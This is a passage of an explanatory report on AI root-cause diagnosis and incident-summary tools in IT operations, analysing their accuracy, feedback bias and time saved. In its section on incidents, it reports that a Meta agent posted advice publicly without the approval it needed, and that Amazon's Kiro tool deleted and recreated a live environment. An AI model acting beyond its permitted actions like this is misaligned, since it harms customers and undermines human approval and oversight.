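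Reusing past fixes can lead to wrong suggestions. One customer's file upload failed with a signature error, and changing how the file's name was encoded fixed it. When a second customer reported the same error, Vigil suggested the same fix, but this customer was using a version of Volcano Engine's software with a known bug. Vigil later added the distinction to its notes.

Nobody approves a card before the customer sees it. The customer has to judge the answer, and the analyst in the chat may be busy with something else. Unwanted cards make this harder. Vigil has a filter that holds back answers too similar to earlier ones, but the published figures imply that it catches few of the unwanted ones. In the test, about 187 of every 1,000 answers were ones Vigil should not post. The filter stopped about 14 of these and also blocked about 15 useful answers.

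### Why a missing click is not a rejection

Early versions of Vigil kept an answer for reuse only if someone had pressed "Accept". Liu and colleagues found that this threw away correct answers, because people troubleshooting under pressure look at the chat and overlook the buttons around it. A missing approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer didn't help, although an approval is good evidence that it did.

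Suppose Vigil posts 100 answers and people use 50 of them, but only one user in five presses the button. The acceptance rate would be only 10%. The rate would also change with the users' workload. If a team presses the button more often on quiet days, the tool would appear better on those days and worst during a major incident.

Liu and colleagues don't publish Vigil's acceptance rate or say how often people overlooked the button, so this is the developers' observation, not a measurement. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) supports it with numbers from a different setting, a tool that explains failed software tests to developers. The tool's feedback rate was 0.0023, still about twice the median at Google. According to the paper, users often don't report a good experience, so negative feedback tends to be overrepresented.

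With so little feedback, the results depend heavily on which responses are counted. Developers at Google marked 51 of the tool's findings as helpful and 30 as not helpful, while reviewers pressed "Please fix" 436 times to ask a colleague to deal with a finding. The developers' verdicts alone were 63% helpful and 37% not helpful. Including the reviewers' requests lowers the "not helpful" share to 5.8%.

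A language model checks Vigil's answers by reading the rest of the chat. If the analyst later gave a different answer, the model deletes or corrects what Vigil had learned. If the analyst agreed, or nobody mentioned the topic again, the model treats Vigil's answer as correct. Vigil's developers left out a "Reject" button because people reject answers for inconsistent reasons, such as a broken link or a missing detail.

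This replaces one bias with another, because a customer who gives up on a wrong answer and asks something else will look satisfied. Counting executed actions, as Microsoft's ActionNex does, has a similar weakness.

### OpsAgent on 10,492 incidents

In *OpsAgent*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested their diagnosis system of the same name at Lenovo, which maintained about 25,000 pieces of infrastructure. OpsAgent runs on an open model with 14 billion parameters, so Lenovo doesn't have to send its logs to an outside company. Ordinary software first turns the logs and measurements into short text descriptions. Three agents then work out when the incident began, what kind of failure it was and which component was at fault, and criticise each other's reasoning before OpsAgent writes a report.

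Over 53 days OpsAgent handled 10,492 incidents, with results that depended heavily on the kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | Share of incidents | Correct diagnoses | Average time to diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as a full disk | About 70% | 97% | 30 seconds |
| Spread across components, or with unclear symptoms | About 30% | 54% | About 6 minutes |
| All | 100% | 84% | 126 seconds |

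The six-minute figure is calculated from the other two times and was not itself published. A company with fewer routine incidents would get a lower overall accuracy even if OpsAgent were just as accurate there on each type of incident.

The on-call engineer checks the report by acting on it. If the service recovers, Lenovo counts the diagnosis as confirmed. If not, the engineer tells OpsAgent it was wrong, and it tries again. OpsAgent could repeat its analysis up to three times for the harder incidents, so the 54% includes diagnoses that were right only on a later attempt. Some failed attempts presumably led engineers to make a useless change to a running system. Recovery is also imperfect evidence of a correct diagnosis, since a restart can bring back a service whatever caused the failure.

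Luo and colleagues write that three experienced engineers used to need about 2.5 hours to resolve an incident, and that OpsAgent reduced this to 126 seconds, but the 126 seconds is only the time to produce a diagnosis. The 2.5 hours is also hard to believe as an average. OpsAgent handled 198 incidents a day, and at that rate the old process would have kept about 185 engineers busy for eight hours every day, mostly with problems like full disks.

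#### Three engineers and 150 reports

Luo and colleagues had three on-call engineers who use OpsAgent rate its reports on 150 randomly chosen incidents, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.6 for consistency, 4.3 for clarity, 4.7 for relevance and 4.0 for rationality.

These are good scores, but none of the four ratings covers correctness. If the sample was typical, about 24 of the 150 reports had the wrong diagnosis, and it would be useful to know how the engineers rated those. The high scores are also less surprising because part of OpsAgent's training reward came from a language model that scored its reasoning on the same four qualities.

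After deployment, Luo and colleagues noticed that engineers often wouldn't trust or act on a diagnosis alone. Acting on a wrong diagnosis may cause a second incident, so engineers want to see how the system reached its conclusion.

In one case, an order-processing application was rejecting requests. OpsAgent attributed the failures to a full disk on a database server. Its report showed that disk use had jumped before the requests began to fail and that the server's logs contained the error "No space left on device". It also ruled out the order service, because that service had slowed down only after its database calls did. An engineer can check each of these points within a minute or two. The engineer handling the incident deleted old files and added disk space, and the service recovered.

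Luo and colleagues don't report how often engineers refused to act, and they didn't compare reports with and without the reasoning. They also say that the evidence in a wrong report still helped engineers, but give no figures. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a study of failed overnight tests at the networking company Westermo, similarly found that engineers valued the log evidence even when they rejected the proposed cause. However, those engineers found detailed reasoning unnecessary or confusing.

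### One Adobe alert, 72 times

*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts from Adobe's online shop. It collects the relevant logs, consults runbooks or recent code changes, runs diagnostic tools and posts a summary for the on-call engineer. A second agent checks the summary and can send it back up to five times. After that, the engineer gets the best available hypothesis, labelled as uncertain.

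Bharadwaj and Tu followed 250 alerts over twelve weeks and compared them with 250 similar alerts from before the agent was introduced. They took the true cause of each incident from its post-incident review, so the study had no raters.

| | On-call engineers | Support staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alert to a usable diagnosis | 18.4 minutes | 33.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Named the right faulty component | 82.4% | 55.6% | 88.4% |

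The agent was much faster than the engineers. Its lead in accuracy amounts to 15 alerts out of 250, which could be due to chance. The engineers' "similar" alerts may also have been harder or easier than the agent's.

A single alert avoids much of that problem. It goes off when a page of the shop contains badly formatted content, and it went off 72 times during the twelve weeks. Bharadwaj and Tu compared these with the 72 previous occurrences, which engineers had handled by hand. The average time to a diagnosis fell from 13.3 minutes to 1.8. They also give the time for each step:

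| Step | By hand | With the agent | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty piece of content in the logs | 5–8 minutes | 30–45 seconds | About 4–7.5 minutes |
| Identify its version and language | 1–2 minutes | 20–30 seconds | About 0.5–1.5 minutes |
| Run a script to find the exact error | 2–3 minutes | 20–30 seconds | About 1.5–2.5 minutes |
| Correct the content and publish it again | 1–2 minutes | Still done by the engineer | None |

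Together, the steps save roughly 6 to 12 minutes per alert, and the measured saving of 11.5 minutes is near the top of that range. Timing started when the alert went off, so the time by hand probably includes some minutes before an engineer looked at it. Over all 72 alerts, the agent saved just under 14 hours, or a little more than an hour a week.

Since the alert is always the same, engineers can't have used the agent only on easy problems. The comparison is good evidence that the agent can carry out a familiar procedure faster than a person. But it doesn't cover unfamiliar failures, and Bharadwaj and Tu don't report how often the agent diagnosed this alert correctly. An ordinary script that ran the same three steps might have saved almost as much time.

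The 72 alerts may also represent far fewer errors, because the alert goes off every minute until someone corrects the content. If an engineer takes 13 minutes to diagnose an error and two to fix it, one faulty page sets off about 15 alerts, so 72 alerts could come from only five pages. With the agent, 72 alerts could come from about 20 pages, because engineers would fix each one sooner. Bharadwaj and Tu argue that each alert needs its own diagnosis, since several pieces of content may contain different errors, but they don't say how many separate errors there were.

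In this case, the engineer reads the agent's summary, makes the correction and publishes it. A mistake by the agent would probably delay her by a few minutes while the checkout page shows an older copy of the content. For other alerts, the agent can restart jobs or clear stored data itself. Bharadwaj and Tu write that people oversee the high-risk actions, but don't specify which ones.

### Log-Insight and its list of evidence

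At Huawei, a single half-hour incident can produce more than two million lines of logs, about 26,000 times as much text as the company's language model accepts in one request. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses statistics to select what the model reads.

Log-Insight samples the logs, separates errors from successes, and flags any value that appears in more than 1% of the error logs and is over three times as common there as in the successful ones. A language model receives the flagged values with a condensed version of the logs and writes a ranked list of possible causes.

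In one incident, Log-Insight flagged a machine address that appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and a client software version that appeared in 26.5%. Neither appeared in any successful log. The report lists these figures in a section called "Forensic Evidence", with the exact log patterns behind each hypothesis. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say that an engineer can check the numbers against the log database in under 30 seconds.

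#### Eleven past incidents

Huawei uses Log-Insight on live incidents, but the accuracy figures come from tests on 11 past incidents. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues ran it ten times on each. A language model scored the results against the causes that engineers had recorded, and a human expert checked a fifth of the scores and agreed with more than 90% of them.

The tool ranked the correct cause among its top three hypotheses in more than 90% of the 110 runs and did not list it in four. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.790. This is the average score across runs, where a run scores 1 if the correct cause comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on. Runs took 27 seconds on average.

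The 110 runs cover only 11 incidents, so a different selection could change the result a lot. Eight of the incidents had fewer than 1,500 lines of logs, and one had 162, which an engineer could read. The best evidence that the statistics help comes from the largest incident, which had 3.54 million lines. Log-Insight scored 0.95 on it, while the same model scored 0.25 with a random sample of the logs.

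In some runs, Log-Insight found the right evidence and gave it to the model, but the model ranked a more interesting explanation first. An engineer who read only the first hypothesis would have been misled, though the right clue was in the evidence list.

#### What engineers did with the list

Huawei's engineers were at first reluctant to act on a generated summary during an outage. According to Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues, they came to use the tool mainly because they could check individual clues before acting on the report. Even engineers who trusted the conclusion used the list of clues to get a sense of the incident and decide what to look at next. These findings come from the operations team's comments. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues don't report how many engineers commented, how often they checked the evidence, or what the acceptance rate was.

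Checking the numbers confirms only that the pattern exists. In the example, the model wrote that the client version was "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the statistic shows only that the version and the errors occurred together. The version may have been faulty, or only customers connected to the failing machines may have been using it. An engineer who confirmed the 26.5% and rolled back the software release could still have left the fault in place. To test the claim, she would have to look for errors from that version on healthy machines.

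### Google's incident summaries

Language models can also save time on writing, and that saving is much easier to measure than time saved on diagnosis. On its security blog, Google (2024) described a tool that drafts summaries of security and privacy incidents for executives, team leads and partner teams. Google estimated that a thorough summary takes a person nearly an hour to write.

Google's tool cut the time to write an incident summary by 51% in a sample of 300. In a separate test, Google showed its security teams 50 summaries written by people and 50 by the model, without revealing which were which, and the teams rated the model's 10% higher. Incident commanders who used the model's drafts of executive updates spent 53% less time writing them. These results don't show whether incidents ended sooner.

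A person presses a button to get a draft summary, then accepts, edits or discards it. Google found that when the ticket contained very little text, the model made up most of the summary, so the tool now doesn't draft one if the input is shorter than 200 tokens.

A summary is easier to review than a diagnosis because the facts should already be in the ticket, but it often still needs correction. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues later tested Google's summaries with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 past incidents. When analysts compared the model's unedited summaries with ones written by people, they found factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and missing details in 35%. When analysts edited the model's drafts, 59% of them needed at least one factual correction.

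Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. But the time saving was much smaller than in Google's post. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. They hadn't worked on the incidents and had to read about them first, which may have hidden some of the saving.

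One analyst valued writing the summary because it made them check that they had answered all the questions they started with. An analyst who only approves a draft may skip that check.

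## What happens when engineers act on a wrong suggestion

In March 2026, news outlets reported that employees at Meta and Amazon had caused serious incidents by following wrong advice from AI tools. Neither company describes the employee as an on-call engineer diagnosing a failure. But an on-call engineer could make the same mistake with any of the tools described so far, by changing a running system based on a plausible answer that later proves wrong.

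### An unapproved answer at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only that engineer should have seen the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking first. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question then followed the advice. For almost two hours, engineers could open company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

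Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said nobody had mishandled user data. The Verge's report doesn't describe the advice, so it's hard to judge how convincing it looked or how easily the engineer who acted on it could have tested it. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks", but didn't name the checks.

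The agent also shared its answer without approval. If it had waited, the engineer who ran it might have spotted the error, or might have passed the answer on without reading it closely. Azure SRE Agent's review mode similarly lacks an approval step for chat posts.

The post carried a disclaimer that it came from an automated system, and Clayton said the employee's reply showed that they knew this, but the disclaimer didn't prevent the mistake. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on labels such as the AWS assistant's "high confidence". One event can't show that labels are useless, though, because we don't hear about the cases in which an employee reads the label, tests the answer and discards it.

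Limiting the agent's access wouldn't have prevented the incident either, because the agent changed nothing itself and only needed a person to trust its output. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, made this point in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta's Diviner can't change a service, but that doesn't protect against an engineer who carries out its bad advice.

Tighter limits on what the employee could change might have helped more. Privacy Guides reports that other security issues also contributed to the incident's severity. ITPro writes that it led to a security review, but doesn't mention a new rule.

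### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website and app had several outages within a week in early March 2026. In a public statement, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or affected AWS.

The statement omits what the advice was and which outage it led to, so the harm from this suggestion is unknown. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents that week. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out for about six hours, but no published source links that outage to the wiki.

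A person who opens an old wiki page may notice when it was last edited or that it names a system that no longer exists. An assistant's answer can leave those clues out, and it may also mix the old page with its own guess. D'Antonio and Xie's assistant made a similar mistake when it recommended checking a log file that didn't exist. A link to the page and the date of its last edit would have let Amazon's engineer check the advice quickly.

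Amazon also says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. It may well be that the wrong advice led to the error and that weak safeguards made its impact so broad. But calling the cause unrelated to AI understates the tool's role, since by Amazon's account the engineer was following the tool's advice.

Amazon says it updated its internal guidance but doesn't describe the change. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that the Financial Times cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about having senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies requiring such approval. Roytburg describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail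 site.

Extra review of critical changes seems sensible whatever the exact rule is, because a reviewer can catch a mistake that came from a model, an old wiki or the engineer's own memory.

An earlier incident at AWS led to a clearer rule, but in that case the tool made the change itself. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that in December 2025 engineers let the coding tool Kiro change a system without human intervention. According to people familiar with the matter, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment of a system that customers use to explore their costs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review.

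### What an experiment could measure

These events show that people sometimes act on wrong advice, but not how often, or how much time a wrong diagnosis usually wastes. A controlled experiment could measure the wasted time by giving engineers right or wrong diagnoses at random and timing their work, but none of the studies in the earlier sections did this. Kramer and colleagues' test of Google's summaries comes closest, because the analysts' editing time included correcting the model's errors, though the analysts were describing past incidents rather than looking for a fault.

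Senja and colleagues planted ten faults to test their assistant. Researchers could ask engineers to diagnose similar planted faults with a right suggestion, a wrong one or none, assigned at random. They could then compare diagnosis times with those of the group given no suggestion to measure how much time a right suggestion saves and a wrong one wastes.

About 40 diagnoses in each group of the experiment would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-minute difference in diagnosis time, if times for similar faults had a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The wrong suggestions should be real model errors, since engineers would quickly dismiss implausible ones and the experiment would underestimate the time lost. Engineers may also be more suspicious in an experiment than they would be at 3 a.m. with customers waiting.

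### How much a wrong suggestion may cost

Until someone runs that experiment, it is still possible to work out how costly a wrong suggestion can be before a tool wastes more time than it saves. Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, s the minutes a right one saves and c the minutes a wrong one costs. The tool saves time on average when

p × s > (1 − p) × c

so c has to be less than s × p / (1 − p). If a right suggestion saves 30 minutes, Diviner's published results give these limits:

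| Diviner's result | Share right | Most a wrong suggestion may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cause, all incidents | 45% | about 25 minutes |
| Useful direction, all incidents | 60% | 45 minutes |
| Exact cause, infrastructure failures | 55% | about 37 minutes |
| Exact cause, memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | about 13 minutes |
| Exact cause, experiment rollouts | 25% | 10 minutes |

If a right diagnosis saves an engineer 30 minutes and a wrong one takes her 20 minutes to rule out, Diviner would save her time overall on infrastructure failures but waste it on experiment rollouts. The 30 minutes is an assumption, because Meta hasn't published how much time a right diagnosis saves.

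The 45% limit may be too strict, because it counts every miss as a wrong suggestion. The GPT-4 agent that Roy and colleagues tested got 34 of 97 causes right, and in 39 of its 63 failures it named no cause. If all 63 failures waste engineers' time, the limit is 16 minutes per failure. If those 39 waste no time, the limit for the other 24 is about 42 minutes each. The actual limit is probably in between, since engineers do spend time rerunning agents that fail.

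The 60% limit is probably too generous, because a useful direction should save less time than the exact cause. Suppose that in 100 incidents, 45 exact diagnoses save 30 minutes each and 15 useful directions save 10 minutes each, for a total of 1,500 minutes. Engineers could then lose up to 37.5 minutes on each of the other 40 suggestions and still break even.

The time an engineer spends checking a suggestion also has to be subtracted from the saving, s. If a right diagnosis saves 30 minutes of searching but takes 10 minutes to verify, s is 20 minutes, and the limit at 45% falls to about 16 minutes.

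However, c includes only the extra time the tool causes engineers to lose. Engineers also follow wrong leads without the tool, and those at Adobe named the wrong component in 17.6% of alerts. A wrong suggestion adds nothing to c if it replaces an equally wrong guess.

#### Rare but serious mistakes

The rule uses average minutes, so it can easily miss events like the ones at Meta and Amazon. Suppose a tool is right 60% of the time, a right suggestion saves 30 minutes and a wrong one loses 15. Over 100 suggestions, the tool saves 1,800 minutes and loses 600, for a net gain of 20 hours. If one of the 40 wrong suggestions causes a new incident that takes engineers 20 hours to clean up, that cancels the gain, even without counting harm to customers.

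Short trials are unlikely to reveal a rare risk of serious incidents. If one suggestion in 500 caused a serious incident, a trial with 232 tickets, like the one at AWS, would have only about a 37% chance of including even one. A review step for risky changes can therefore be worthwhile even if reviewers almost never find a problem.

### Showing fewer suggestions

A company can improve the balance by withholding the suggestions that are most likely to be wrong, as Meta does with its ranked lists of code changes. Here is an invented example with 100 suggestions, where a right one saves 30 minutes and a wrong one costs 30:

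| | Right | Wrong | Minutes saved | Minutes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show all 100 | 45 | 55 | 1,350 | 1,650 | −300 |
| Withhold 10 right and 35 wrong | 35 | 20 | 1,050 | 600 | +450 |

Withholding some suggestions avoids 1,050 minutes of losses but gives up 300 minutes of savings. Engineers then get a suggestion in only 55 cases, but 64% of those suggestions are right.

The gain depends on which suggestions the tool withholds, and only 10 of the 45 it withheld here were right. If it had withheld 45 at random, the remaining 55 would have had the same accuracy as before, and engineers would still have lost about 165 minutes.

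The break-even rule also shows where to set the threshold. Rearranged, it says that a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of being right is greater than c / (s + c). When a right suggestion saves 30 minutes, the threshold depends on the cost of a wrong one:

| Cost of a wrong suggestion | Show it if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 67% |

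To set the threshold without guessing, a company needs to know how much time wrong suggestions waste and how often suggestions with a given confidence are right. If the diagnoses that Meta's agent gave with "85% confidence" were right 85% of the time, they would be worth showing even if each wrong one wasted more than two and a half hours.

When confidence is low, a tool could show its evidence and leave out its conclusion instead of always withholding the whole report. This would give the engineer something to check without pushing her towards an answer. Huawei's Log-Insight, for example, sometimes ranked the wrong cause first even though the right clue was in its list of evidence.

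### What the studies measured

None of the studies reports how much time engineers lost to wrong suggestions. Most report how often a tool was right, and some report time saved.

| Tool | Share right | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| RCACopilot | 77%, on past incidents | No figure |
| Azure SRE Agent | 75%, on novel incidents | About 1.4 hours per incident, with no method given |
| Meta's ranker of code changes | 42%, counting lists of five | No figure |
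| Diviner | 45% exact cause, 60% useful direction | Mitigation time about 52% lower, without random assignment |
| AWS runbook assistant | No figure | No reliable figure |
| OpsAgent | 84% | Diagnosis time compared with an estimate for engineers |
| Adobe's agent | 88% | About 16 minutes per diagnosis |

The time savings for Diviner and Adobe's agent cover all the incidents that the researchers compared, so they already include the time lost to wrong suggestions. If the comparison were fair, they would show whether the tool helps on average, but not how to improve it. Suppose a tool is right 60% of the time and saves an average of 6 minutes per incident. Right suggestions might save 30 minutes and wrong ones waste 30, or right ones might save 10 and wrong ones waste none. In the first case, the company should withhold any suggestion that is less than 50% likely to be right, and in the second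 it should show them all.

Adobe's agent probably saves more time than it wastes. If a right diagnosis saves 16 minutes and 88.4% are right, wrong ones would have to waste about two hours each, on average, to cancel the savings. Engineers would probably notice a wrong diagnosis much sooner, because many of Adobe's alerts were repeats of the same familiar problem. Diviner investigates harder incidents and is wrong more often, so whether it helps could depend on how much time a wrong diagnosis wastes, which we don't know.

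So far the evidence on lost time is mostly anecdotes and worries, like one owner's in Microsoft's GPT-3 study. Companies could estimate the loss from records that many of them already keep. They could find incidents where the tool suggested a different cause from the one a review later established, then look at the queries engineers ran next. The time from the first query that tested the wrong cause to the first one that moved on from it would be a rough measure of c. It would miss time engineers spent thinking or talking, and it would include time from some who would have tested the same cause without the tool. Even so, a few dozen incidents would be enough to tell whether wrong suggestions typically waste 5 minutes or an hour.
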